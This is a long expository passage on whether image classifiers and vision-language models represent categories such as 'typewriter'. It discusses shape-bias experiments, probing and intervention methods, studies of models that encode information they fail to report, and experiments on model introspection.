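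Before training, the weights are random and so are the answers. During training, a loss function compares the network's output with the label people gave the photograph. The usual loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the labelled class. In the example, the loss is 0.17 if the label is "typewriter keyboard" and 3.17 if it is "accordion". The training program changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this for a very large number of photographs.

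The network classifies photographs without using the word "typewriter". It produces a row of numbers, and people keep a separate list that names each position in the row. If somebody swapped "typewriter" and "accordion" on the list, the program would print "accordion" for typewriters, although every weight and score would be the same. The printed name therefore gives us no information about how the network represents the photograph beyond which position had the highest score.

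The words of Jules F., the optic aphasic, were also a poor guide to how he represented things, but his examiners could watch his gestures. A classifier only produces scores, so researchers have to compare its scores for different pictures or examine the activity of its units.

### What the label could stand for

The network might represent the photograph as showing a typewriter keyboard, as showing rows of small round keys, or as having whatever separates the photographs with this label from the rest of the collection.

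Achille and Soatto (2022) point out in *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts* that a label on a finite set of pictures does not define a concept. Photographs labelled "kitchen" could also be examples of "indoors", "furniture" or "white stuff". The labeller meant kitchens, but the network receives only the pictures and the label. To rule out the alternatives, the collection would have to include kitchens that vary in every way kitchens can, including outdoor ones. If most of the typewriters in a collection are black, have round keys and stand on wooden tables, a network can lower its loss by responding to any of these features.

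Freiesleben distinguishes four kinds of feature that a classifier could use. The first defines the class. The second is a reliable sign of the class that people also use, such as round keys for typewriters. The third is a reliable sign that people do not use, such as a fine pattern in the object's texture. The fourth appears with the class only in a particular collection of images, as the wooden tables might. For example, one network learned to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background.

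The content of the frog's state was indeterminate in a similar way, and some philosophers tried to settle it by appealing to natural selection. Training seems to offer a clearer answer, because we know that it rewarded a low loss on these photographs with these labels. But if somebody labelled an adding machine "typewriter keyboard" by mistake, training rewarded the network for repeating the mistake, so by this standard the network is right about the adding machine. One could say instead that the classifier's function is to detect typewriter keyboards because the people who made the collection wanted it to. The network would then represent typewriters because of their intentions, even if its units responded only to round keys.

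### Texture, shape and other shortcuts

Experiments can at least show which features affect a classifier's scores. In the late 2010s, Robert Geirhos and his colleagues made pictures that gave one object the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. People usually identified the object by its shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that standard networks such as ResNet-50 favour the texture on 70 to 80 per cent of trials. For several years, many researchers took this preference to show that such networks recognise objects by texture.

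The usual measure, known as shape bias, is

shape bias = *N*(shape) / (*N*(shape) + *N*(texture)),

where the two numbers count the answers that match the shape and those that match the texture. A network that gives 50 shape answers and 150 texture answers scores 0.25. So does a network that gives one shape answer, three texture answers and hundreds of answers that match neither. The score therefore doesn't tell us how well a network recognises objects by shape.

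Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, find further faults in the experiment. The patches of "texture" also contained colours, contours and parts of outlines. They filled the background as well as the object, so the network had more texture than shape to use. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also gives examples in which the texture still contains shape. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, removing the texture from the background raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on restyled pictures did.

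Burgert and colleagues therefore ran a different experiment that weakened one kind of feature at a time. They took 800 photographs in 16 everyday categories. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into squares and shuffled them, using 9 squares to disrupt the overall shape and 36 to disrupt the shapes of parts. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose a category from an alphabetical list.

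A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 per cent of its original accuracy when the texture was weakened. It kept 83 per cent when the photographs were cut into 9 shuffled squares, but only 28 per cent when they were cut into 36. With 36 squares, people kept 76 per cent, a ResNet-50 trained with a more modern method kept 62 per cent, and a newer network, ConvNeXtV2, kept 65 per cent. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on the shapes of small parts, and that better training reduces this reliance.

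The experiment did not weaken all features equally. By the researchers' own measurements, a filter almost identical to the one they used left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 squares left less than a fifth of the shape. The network might have done much worse with no texture. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the older claim that the network relies most on texture.

The researchers also tested broad categories. They added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes in a category and counted the answer as correct if the total was above 0.5. For a category such as "keyboard", the invented probabilities above would give 0.844 + 0.114 = 0.958. A network could therefore pass without distinguishing typewriters from computers.

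A network's training pictures also affect which features it relies on. In the same study, networks for medical images relied more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that networks rely more on shape if their training imitates how human vision develops, although it measures this with the shape-bias score.

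Other pictures cause errors that no person would make. Freiesleben describes a small printed patch that made classifiers label almost anything beside it "toaster", and a photograph of a panda that a classifier labelled "gibbon" after researchers added noise too faint to see. Some of the features these tricks exploit reliably indicate a class in ordinary photographs, although people do not use them. If the network's state represents toasters, the patch makes it wrong, but if it represents the patterns that usually distinguish photographs of toasters, it may be accurate, because the patch may have those patterns.

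### Harding's three conditions

A feature that affects the scores need not be one that any state of the network represents. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for saying that activity in part of a network represents a property. She had language models in mind, but the conditions can also apply to image classifiers:

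- The activity carries information about the property.
- The network uses this information to perform its task.
- The activity could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Suppose the property is having round keys rather than square ones. An experimenter can test whether a layer carries information about it by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes the layer's activity as input. She trains the probe on some photographs of keyboards and tests it on others. If half of the keyboards have round keys, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. If the probe's average loss on new photographs is 0.2 bits, at most 0.2 bits of uncertainty remain once we know the activity, so the activity carries at least 0.8 bits of information about the keys. Dretske's stricter definition requires the full bit.

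The probe could succeed even if the rest of the network ignored the information the probe found. Harding's test of whether the network uses this information is to remove it from the activity and leave other information alone. If the network uses it, the network's output should get worse in a way that fits the property.

For example, in a small invented network, one unit's value, *x*, is 2 for round keys and 0 for square ones. The score for "typewriter keyboard" is 3 + *x*, the score for "computer keyboard" is 5 − *x*, and the score for "accordion" is always 2. A photograph of a typewriter with round keys makes *x* = 2, so the scores are 5, 3 and 2, as in the earlier example. The experimenter then changes *x* by hand.

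| Value of *x* | "Typewriter keyboard" | "Computer keyboard" | "Accordion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (round keys) | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 1 (no information) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| 0 (square keys) | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.04 |

At *x* = 1 the network cannot distinguish between the two kinds of keyboard, but it still gives "accordion" a low probability. Its output should degrade in this way if it was using *x* as information about the keys. If the network had started to output "accordion" instead, the experimenter would probably have disturbed some other information.

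Setting *x* to 0 makes the network mislabel the typewriter as "computer keyboard", which shows that later processing treats this value as a sign of square keys. Harding's test for misrepresentation starts instead with an error that the network makes without interference. Suppose that glare on a typewriter's keys makes *x* = 0, and the network labels it "computer keyboard". If raising *x* to 2 corrects the label, we have reason to say that the activity had misrepresented the keys as square.

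In this network, *x* represents the shape of the keys. Showing that a network represents something as a typewriter would be harder. The experimenter would have to remove the information about typewriters but leave the information about round keys, black metal and everything else that goes with typewriters. Harding suggests checking this with further probes, whose results should be the same before and after the intervention. She allows that if nobody can change the information about one property without changing the information about the other, it may be indeterminate which of them the activity represents. Block's clusters of low-level properties raise the same difficulty for human vision, but researchers can intervene on a network's activity much more precisely than on a brain's.

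Real interventions have given mixed results. Freiesleben reviews a method called network dissection, which compares the part of a picture where a unit is active with the part where people see, for example, an aeroplane. The score is the area the two parts share divided by the total area they cover. If each part covers 100 small squares and they share 8, the score is 8/192, or about 0.04, which was enough for the researchers to count the unit as a detector. One network had 37 units for aeroplanes. Removing units reduced performance on a class by only about 8 per cent on average, though by 50 per cent in one case. Freiesleben concludes that there is little evidence that single units represent human concepts.

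A category could still be spread across many units. Researchers can also train a probe to find a direction in the activity of a whole layer, then move the activity along that direction to see whether the classifier's answer changes. They have found this way that one classifier used red to recognise fire engines and another associated aprons with women. But the direction depends on the example pictures. If basketballs are the only orange things in them, a direction that seems to stand for basketballs may stand for orange.

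*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects Harding's condition about misrepresentation, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation do not by themselves explain a system's successes and failures. This may be a good reason to leave the condition out of a test for whether a state represents anything at all, but representing-as requires the possibility of error.

A state can also meet all three of Harding's conditions without being a belief. Harding says she is concerned with representations in the parts of a system, not with what the whole system takes to be true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) compares her conditions with its own conditions for belief in language models, which include accuracy as well as use.

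### Categories without labels

Training a network to sort pictures also changes how similar its responses to them are. In *Categorical Perception*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021) made series of pictures that changed gradually from one category to another, and measured how much the activity in each layer changed at each step. In trained networks, the activity changed most near the boundary between the categories. This effect was stronger in deeper layers and sometimes absent in the earliest layer.

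Their explanation is that a network gains little from distinguishing two pictures that are both clearly cats, whereas near the boundary between categories a small difference can change the right answer. So a middle layer can have a stretched scale, like the one Green proposed for infants' colour vision, without having a unit that stands for either category. But in these networks the scale became stretched because the last layer had to sort pictures into categories. If infants' vision were similar, a stretched scale would be indirect evidence that some later process sorts colours into categories.

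Networks can also learn to group unlabelled pictures. In the DINO family, which researchers at Facebook introduced in 2021, two versions of a network receive different parts or altered copies of the same photograph. Training adjusts the first version so that its output matches the second's, while the second changes slowly to follow the first. Further steps prevent both from giving the same output for every photograph. After training, photographs of the same kind of thing tend to produce similar activity, so someone can classify a new photograph by finding the labelled photographs that produce the most similar activity and using their label.

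DINO has no output reserved for typewriters, so it produces nothing that resembles a report that something is a typewriter. If it represents typewriters as a category, it does so without being able to report it. But people do the sorting here, as they did with the brain scans of two-month-olds. The network may only place similar pictures close together, and the wooden decoy example showed that being close to ducks is not enough to be represented as a duck.

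DINO's training gives some reason to expect more than this. One version of the network may receive the keys of a typewriter and the other its carriage, which looks quite different. To give matching outputs, the network has to respond to something the two parts have in common. That could be that they are parts of a typewriter, but it could also be the colour of the metal, the lighting or the table. Interventions like Harding's could help decide between these possibilities.

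CLIP, a network trained on photographs and their captions, groups things that look even less alike. Piater and colleagues report that some of its units respond to spiders, spiders' webs, the comic-book hero Spider-Man and pictures of the written word "spider". A written word does not look like a spider, so these units have something in common with the response that let the chimpanzees Sherman and Austin sort the lexigrams for foods. But the units also respond to a man in a costume, so they do not stand for spiders in particular. They may indicate only that something has to do with spiders. They also depend on captions that people wrote.

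### What people and networks find similar

Researchers can also compare how people and networks group the same objects. In one task, people see three objects and choose the one least like the others. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) used such choices to test networks. It reports that because people often disagree, no method could predict more than about 67 per cent of the choices, compared with 33 per cent by chance.

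In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) compared 4.7 million such choices by people about 1,854 objects with choices they simulated for VGG-16, an older classifier trained on ImageNet. They gave the network 13 photographs of each object and recorded the activity in the layer just before the scores. They measured the similarity of two photographs by multiplying each unit's activity for one photograph by its activity for the other and adding up the products.

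Suppose there are only two units, one for rows of keys and one for dark metal. Their activity is (4, 3) for a typewriter, (4, 0) for a computer keyboard and (0, 4) for a sewing machine. The similarity between the typewriter and the keyboard is 4 × 4 + 3 × 0 = 16. It is 12 between the typewriter and the sewing machine, and 0 between the keyboard and the sewing machine. The typewriter and keyboard are the most similar pair, so the sewing machine is the odd one out. A person might make the same choice because the other two machines are for writing.

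The researchers simulated 20 million choices. They looked for a small set of dimensions that would predict the choices, and found 68 for people and 70 for the network. Raters who did not know which dimensions were which judged whether each was mainly about looks, such as "round", mainly about meaning, such as "food-related", or a mixture. Dimensions of meaning clearly dominated for people, whereas the network had many more that were visual or mixed. The two sets of similarities were moderately correlated (0.55).

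Even dimensions that seemed to match turned out to differ. One of the network's dimensions seemed to represent animals, but it had high values for some cages and pieces of mesh and very low values for some animals. The network and people also often made the same choice based on different dimensions. So a network and a person may both group a typewriter with a computer keyboard without both representing the typewriter as something to write with.

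People can use everything they know about objects in this task, so it measures judgement as well as vision. Mahner and colleagues accept that people's basic recognition of objects may also depend mainly on how things look. If Burge is right that vision probably has no attributive for things like teacups, the network could differ from human judgement in the same way human vision does.

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the same kind of task to models that had learned from language. They collected 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects and found 66 dimensions, many of them easy to interpret. These dimensions matched patterns of activity in several areas of the human brain, including one that specialises in faces. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) identifies the models as ChatGPT-3.5,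 which works with text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts pictures. Xinhua (2025) reported that the choices of models that accept pictures agreed better with people's.

Du and colleagues say that the models' representations are not identical to human ones but share important features with them. Some agreement is unsurprising, because the models learned from text in which people describe typewriters as machines for writing. A text model could group typewriters with computer keyboards from such descriptions without being able to recognise either in a photograph. Both models are several years old, so the results do not show how closely current ones resemble people.

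### Stand-ins for concepts and genuine abstractions

The philosopher Florian Boge denies that such networks learn concepts. As Freiesleben summarises his view, they develop "functional concept proxies", which can stand in for a concept in certain contexts but do not capture its meaning or its relations to other concepts. The ImageNet classifier's score for "typewriter keyboard" fits this description well, because the classifier can use it to sort photographs but not to conclude that a typewriter needs a ribbon.

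In a 2018 article, Cameron Buckner argues that convolutional networks, such as ResNet-50 and VGG-16, can help explain how a brain learns abstractions from examples. A convolutional layer applies the same small detector everywhere in the picture. Many networks then keep only the strongest response in each area, so a round key produces much the same activity if it moves slightly to one side. After many such steps, the activity depends less on where the keys are and more on what kind of thing they belong to. Buckner calls this "transformational abstraction". It resembles Dretske's account of how a child learns to recognise daffodils.

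These views are compatible, because a network can abstract from detail and still be unable to reason with the result. Freiesleben notes that Buckner makes no claim about whether the abstractions are human concepts. If having a concept requires meeting the generality constraint, Boge is right about the ImageNet classifier. But on Block's view, lacking a concept would not prevent a network from representing something as a typewriter.

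Standard image classifiers also have no memory. Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021), in *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks*, write that such classifiers "lack any concept of an object". The network processes each picture separately, so if a typewriter disappears behind a screen, nothing in the network continues to represent it. Even the infants who ignored changes of colour expected the hidden object to remain the same in other ways.

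Freiesleben views networks more favourably than Boge does, partly because he sets a lower standard for having learned a concept. He requires only that a network be fairly good at deciding what the concept applies to and at performing certain tasks with it. He finds the evidence mixed. Engineers can often adapt a trained network to a new task with few new examples, which would be hard to explain if it had learned only accidental features of its original training data. But the panda and the toaster patch show that networks also rely on features people do not use. He thinks networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones, and that programs which generate pictures or text are more likely to represent concepts than programs which only classify. A program that can describe a typewriter, answer questions about it and pick one out in a photograph uses the category in several ways,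 and researchers can test whether it does so consistently.

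## Models that encode a category they fail to report

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures in words. Researchers can show it a photograph of a typewriter and ask what the object is, who might use it or where the paper goes. If the answer is wrong, they can train probes on the model's internal activity to test whether some part of it distinguished typewriters from other things. In several studies some part did, so these models at least look like the patients who recognise an object but cannot name it.

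### How the two networks fit together

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a row of numbers, changes these rows layer by layer, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. To write a sentence, it adds a likely token to the text and repeats the process.

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) describes three parts that language models often have when they also accept pictures. An encoder, such as CLIP or DINOv2 (a later version of DINO), turns each patch of the picture into a row of numbers. A small network called a projector converts these rows into the form the language model uses for tokens. The language model then processes them along with the question, as if the patches were extra words.

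A wrong answer can therefore have three sources. The encoder may fail to distinguish typewriters from other things, the projector may lose the distinction, or the language model may receive it but not use it.

### Photographs that a model could not name

Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, tested ten such models, now several years old, on ImageNet and other collections. They asked each model what type of object was in a photograph and counted the answer as correct if it contained the name of the class. LLaVA-1.5 got 22.8 per cent right. Its encoder comes from CLIP, which by itself got 74.8 per cent right. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing its activity for the photograph with its activity for phrases such as "a photo of a typewriter keyboard" and choosing the closest phrase.

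This comparison exaggerates the gap because CLIP chose from a list of 1,000 names, while LLaVA had no list. If LLaVA had answered "typewriter" for a typewriter keyboard, the researchers would have counted this as a mistake. They therefore also calculated the probability LLaVA assigned to each of the 1,000 names and took the most probable as its answer. The best version of this method raised LLaVA's score to 47.6 per cent, still far below CLIP's.

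The researchers trained a probe on the activity in LLaVA's last layer to find out where the information was lost. The probe classified 77.1 per cent of the photographs correctly, compared with 85.2 per cent for a similar classifier trained on the encoder. So most of the information had passed through the projector and the whole language model without affecting the answer.

The cause seems to have been too little training in connecting pictures with names. LLaVA named 82.7 per cent of photographs correctly in classes whose names occurred more than 10,000 times in its training data, but only 3.0 per cent in classes whose names occurred fewer than 10 times. CLIP's accuracy did not depend on these frequencies. When the researchers trained only the projector on labelled photographs, LLaVA's score rose to 85.7 per cent. The encoder could already distinguish the classes and the language model could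 produce their names, but the projector had not learned to connect the classes to their names.

Before further training, LLaVA often failed to use an object's category to reach conclusions, as well as to name it. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 write multiple-choice questions based on Wikipedia pages. After filtering, they had 2,000 questions, none of which named the object. For example, one shows a guinea pig and asks which region it comes from. LLaVA answered 55.9 per cent correctly when told what the object was, but only 38 per cent when it had just the picture. Training on ImageNet photographs together with its original data raised the picture-only score to 49.8 per cent.

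In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues describe two steps in answering such questions. The model must first form a representation of the thing in the picture and then recall facts about it. If the representation forms only in the late layers, the earlier layers that recall facts cannot use it.

### Matching parts of two pictures

Fu and colleagues used tasks that people can do by looking, without knowing any names. In one, a dot marks a point on an object in one picture, and the model must choose the matching point from four dots in a second picture. The match may be the same part of a different animal, such as the left leg, or a part with the same function, such as a handle. To test the encoder alone, the researchers compared its activity at the first dot with that at each of the other four and took the most similar as its answer. They also asked the whole model the same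 questions with a blank picture.

These are the percentages of correct answers with DINOv2 as the encoder:

| Task | Encoder alone | Whole model | Whole model, blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same part of two objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Parts with the same function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Same point in two views of a scene | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Which object is closer | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
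| Which picture has the same style | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Which picture shows a different object | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

On most of these tasks, the model did hardly better with the picture than without it. Its answers were also spread over the options in much the same way either way, as if they came from a bias toward certain letters.

The researchers then repeated the encoder test on the activity in the projector and in each layer of the language model. The information mostly remained, though on two tasks it dropped sharply in the last layer. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports an earlier loss on another task, separating objects from their surroundings. On that task, visual information increased through the first two-thirds of the language model and then fell steeply.

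Fu and colleagues also trained each part of the model separately on 5,000 examples of each task, changing the same number of weights in each part. Training the language model helped most, so they call it the bottleneck. For LLaVA, training the projector had been enough, perhaps because naming an object only requires converting the picture to the right word, whereas matching two dots requires the language model to find both and compare them. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, interfered with the processing of pictures in three models and found that the language model could largely make up for the damage, so the language model is not always the weak part.

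When testing the encoder, the researchers specified where the dots were and compared the right patches themselves, while the whole model had to find the dots on its own. The whole model's failure may therefore be partly a failure to make the comparison, rather than a failure to report its result.

### Hidden knowledge

Models that work only with text can also contain information that does not appear in their answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, propose a way to measure it. They collect many possible answers to a question, some right and some wrong, and give each a score. The measure, *K*, is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher score:

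*K* = (pairs ranked correctly) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer).

They calculate *K* with scores from the model's outputs, such as the probability that it will generate the answer, and again with scores from its internal activity. For the internal score, the model reads the question and a proposed answer, and a probe estimates from the resulting activity whether the answer is right. If the internal *K* is clearly higher than every *K* they get from outputs, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

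For example, suppose the question is which company made the Valentine typewriter. The right answer is Olivetti, and the numbers below are invented.

| Proposed answer | Probability of generating it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Remington (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Olivetti (right) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Underwood (wrong) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Hermes (wrong) | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| The Olivetti company (right) | 0.02 | 0.60 |

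Two right answers and three wrong ones make six pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The model's probabilities rank "Olivetti" above "Underwood" and "Hermes", and "the Olivetti company" above none of the wrong answers, so *K* is 2/6, or 0.33. The probe's scores rank "Olivetti" above all three wrong answers and "the Olivetti company" above two, so *K* is 5/6, or 0.83. The model would usually answer "Remington", although its activity separates right from wrong answers fairly well.

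Gekhman and colleagues applied the measure to three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They asked roughly 1,700 questions about manufacturers, authors, record labels and spouses, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. Internal *K* was higher than external *K* for every model and every type of question. On average it was 40 per cent higher, which is the difference between an external *K* of 0.5 and an internal *K* of 0.7. The gap was 57 per cent for Google's Gemma and 14 per cent for Meta's Llama.

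On about 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. For instance, when asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma put most of its probability on BMW, which makes an engine called B58. The probe ranked both "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above all the wrong answers, but none of the 1,000 attempts produced "Volvo Buses".

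The probe had an advantage because the researchers trained it on other questions with marked answers and did not adjust the output scores in a similar way. But this training could not have given it the answers to the test questions. At most, the probe could have learned what activity looks like when a proposed answer is right.

One of the output scores was the probability that the model would say "True" when asked whether a proposed answer was correct. In every comparison, this score outperformed the probability of generating the answer, and it accounts for most of the difference between Llama and the others. A model can therefore fail to produce an answer that it would accept if someone else proposed it. Gekhman and colleagues compare this with having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

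A high *K* does not show that a model believes the answer. The researchers acknowledge that *K* does not test whether the model connects the answer with related facts. A model could rank "Olivetti" first and still be wrong about where Olivetti was based.

### Representations that a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the representations that a model *can* report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They worked at the AI company Anthropic and mainly studied its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The title refers to a theory that information in the brain becomes available for speech and reasoning when it enters a shared "workspace" that many other processes can access.

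Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the model's activity for each token it can produce. They calculate how a small change to the activity in one layer would affect the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones, and average the result over a thousand texts:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer, *t*′) / ∂*h*(chosen layer, *t*), for *t*′ at or after *t*.

Here *h* is the activity and *t* and *t*′ are positions in the text. Combining *J* with the weights that turn final activity into token scores gives the directions. Suppose a push of size 0.1 in some direction raises the later score for "spider" by 0.3 in one text, 0.1 in another and 0.2 in a third. The average effect is then 2 units of score per unit of push. Averaging picks out what tends to make the model output "spider" across many contexts, even if it is not about to do so in the current one.

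Usually only about 25 of these directions are active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the patterns that a few of them can form together.

To test whether the directions affect what the model reports, the researchers told the model to think of a sport and then name it. The "soccer" direction was active just before the answer, and the model said "Soccer". When they swapped the activity levels of the "soccer" and "rugby" directions, the model said "Rugby".

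This is not very surprising, because the researchers had chosen the directions for their effect on words. A better test is whether the model also uses them to reason. Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model continued with "8". The word "spider" appeared in neither the text nor the answer, but its direction was active in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed to "6". Such swaps produced the expected answer for 70 per cent of 50 similar texts.

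They then tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activity. They divided the model's recorded activity for a concept into a part inside the J-space, which made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, and a remainder. When they repeated the naming experiment and exchanged only the J-space part, the new item was among the model's five most probable answers in 59 per cent of trials. The figure was 5 per cent when they exchanged the remainder, scaled to the same size, and 88 per cent when they used the pure word directions.

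Much of the model's processing still takes place outside the J-space. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it still detected an inserted French sentence.

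Something outside the J-space therefore guided the model's choice of Spanish words while it reported French. In another experiment, the model broke lines of text at about the right length although no number appeared in the J-space. Numbers did appear there when the researchers asked how long a line was. So the model could use information about length without having it in a reportable form, and could put it into that form when asked.

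The J-space probably doesn't exactly match what the model can report. The basic method finds only concepts with single-token names, and the researchers say it captures the workspace incompletely. If a model's vocabulary splits "typewriter" into two tokens, the lens has no single direction for it.

### Asking models about their own states

In these experiments the model mostly reported on a text or an answer, but other experiments ask it directly about its own activity. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told a model that they might have inserted a "thought" into it, and added activity corresponding to a concept on only some trials. The models sometimes identified the trials with added activity and named the concept. Claude Opus 4.1, for instance, correctly reported a concept related to text in capital letters.

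Adding activity for "lightning" might make a model more likely to say "lightning" whatever the question, so naming the concept is not enough to show that the model detected it. The model also has to distinguish these trials from trials with no added activity. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the instructions to the model state that half of the trials have an added concept and half do not. A model that always claimed to detect something would be right half of the time without detecting anything. If it made the claim on 30 of 50 trials with an added concept and on 28 of 50 without one, its 60 per cent success rate on the trials with a concept would be very weak evidence of detection.

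Gurnee and colleagues ran a version of this experiment with their word directions. They began the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought. Even when they had added nothing, the most probable next word was "elephant", and the lens showed that the direction for "elephant" was already active while the model read the question. They then added the direction for a different concept at that stage, testing 100 concepts in all, and the model named the added concept in most trials. It did not say the word elsewhere in its answer, so the addition had not simply made it more likely to say the word everywhere. When they added only the part of a concept's activity outside the J-space, the model rarely reported the concept, even when the addition was several times stronger.

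Even a correct report may include invented details. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests that the instructions may have prompted Claude Opus 4.1 to embellish when it described the added concept as "overly intense". *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) summarises other studies in which models' reports of their own learned tendencies were only partly accurate, and in which vision-language models described pictures they had not been shown. Given these results, a model's statement that it sees a typewriter is weak evidence about its internal activity, as is its failure to say so.

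### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

The main objection to claims about hidden categories is that a probe can find information the model never uses. The probe on LLaVA's last layer learned ImageNet's classes from labelled photographs. A classifier trained this way might learn to sort photographs into groups that play no part in the model's processing, provided the model's activity differs between them.

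Researchers can check whether a probe has found anything by retraining it on shuffled labels. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes doing this a thousand times for each probe and marking only scores higher than 95 per cent of the shuffled-label scores. It also notes that a low score does not prove the information is absent, because another kind of probe might find it. Some of the evidence from pictures needs no such check because no classifier was trained for the task. CLIP matched photographs with names this way, and Fu and colleagues matched most of their dots.

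These precautions show that the information is there, but not that the model uses it, as Harding's conditions require. *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026; not the Zhang who tested LLaVA) examined whether newer models use such information. In one task, the model sees a picture of four squiggles, one of them marked, and a second picture with the same four in new places. It has to say which squiggle in the second picture matches the marked one. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41 per cent correctly. Comparing the model's activity at the right places in the two pictures gave the correct answer every time, but the matching squiggles were identical, so this shows little more than that the pictures contained the answer.

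A fairer probe, which used only the activity at the position from which the model produces its answer, was correct 64 per cent of the time. Zhang also corrected the model's outputs for any preference for particular letters, and a gap of 21 points remained. The gap was nearly the same for shapes that have names, so the lack of a name for a shape does not explain it.

Zhang then changed the activity along the three directions that the probe used. Removing that activity, doubling it or quadrupling it changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Changes at the same place could affect the answer, since adding activity for a different letter switched it on about 3 or 4 per cent of squiggle trials, compared with at most 0.4 per cent for random changes of the same size. So the model was not using the answer that the probe had found, at least not in the form the probe read.

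The result was different for matching the same part across two objects, such as two animals. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 44 per cent correctly, and a probe at the answer position did no better. But comparing the model's activity at the relevant places in the pictures did 16 points better than that probe. The information was present earlier in the model but never reached the position where it could affect the answer.

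Zhang traced the comparison of the two pictures to 32 attention heads, components that carry information from one position to another. Scrambling the information these heads carried from the first picture greatly reduced accuracy on the squiggles, while scrambling other heads had much less effect. Training only these 32 heads, which contain 0.02 per cent of the weights, improved the matching of parts by at least 25 points. The model therefore probably already had most of what it needed for this task, though the training may also have taught it something new.

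Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, avoided this doubt by not training anything. They used the model's own deep layers to find the region of a picture relevant to a question, and then highlighted that region. This improved accuracy in several families of models, so the models must have had some information about where to look that they were not fully using.

### A lost route to speech or no representation at all

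An optic aphasic who cannot name a watch can often mime winding it. A model whose problem is likewise only with words should be able to use the category in some other way. LLaVA mostly fails this test, because it also had trouble answering questions about objects when it did not need to name them. It is more like the patient who could not recognise a stethoscope by sight but knew what one was when he touched it. LLaVA's language model contained some facts about guinea pigs, and it answered more questions when the researchers supplied the name, but it often failed to retrieve those facts from the picture.

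It is harder to say whether anything in LLaVA represents a rare class, such as a dog breed whose name rarely appeared in its training data. CLIP's encoder can produce the same activity for a photograph whether it runs alone or as part of LLaVA. CLIP uses this activity to match the photograph with the right name, but the activity may have almost no effect on LLaVA's answers about the breed. Neander determines what a state represents by looking at the system that produces it, so she could say that the activity represents the same thing in both models. Millikan looks instead at the system that uses the state. On her view, the activity could represent the breed in CLIP and nothing so specific in LLaVA, even though a probe would find the same information in both.

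Zhang's squiggles are different, because the probe's answer was close to the model's output but had no detectable effect on it, and nobody has found anything else the model uses it for. Until someone does, there is little reason to say that the system as a whole represents the match, even though the probe can recover 64 per cent of the answers. The parts of animals are more like LLaVA's breeds, since the model's activity for the pictures contains the information and a little training lets the rest of the model use it.

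When the model accepts an answer that it would not have produced, hidden knowledge is closer to a problem with words, because the model can use the information for one kind of report but not for another. If only the probe can pick out the right answer, we have the same reason for doubt as with the squiggles. Gekhman and colleagues did not change the activity that their probe read, so we can't tell from their results which of these answers the model could use.

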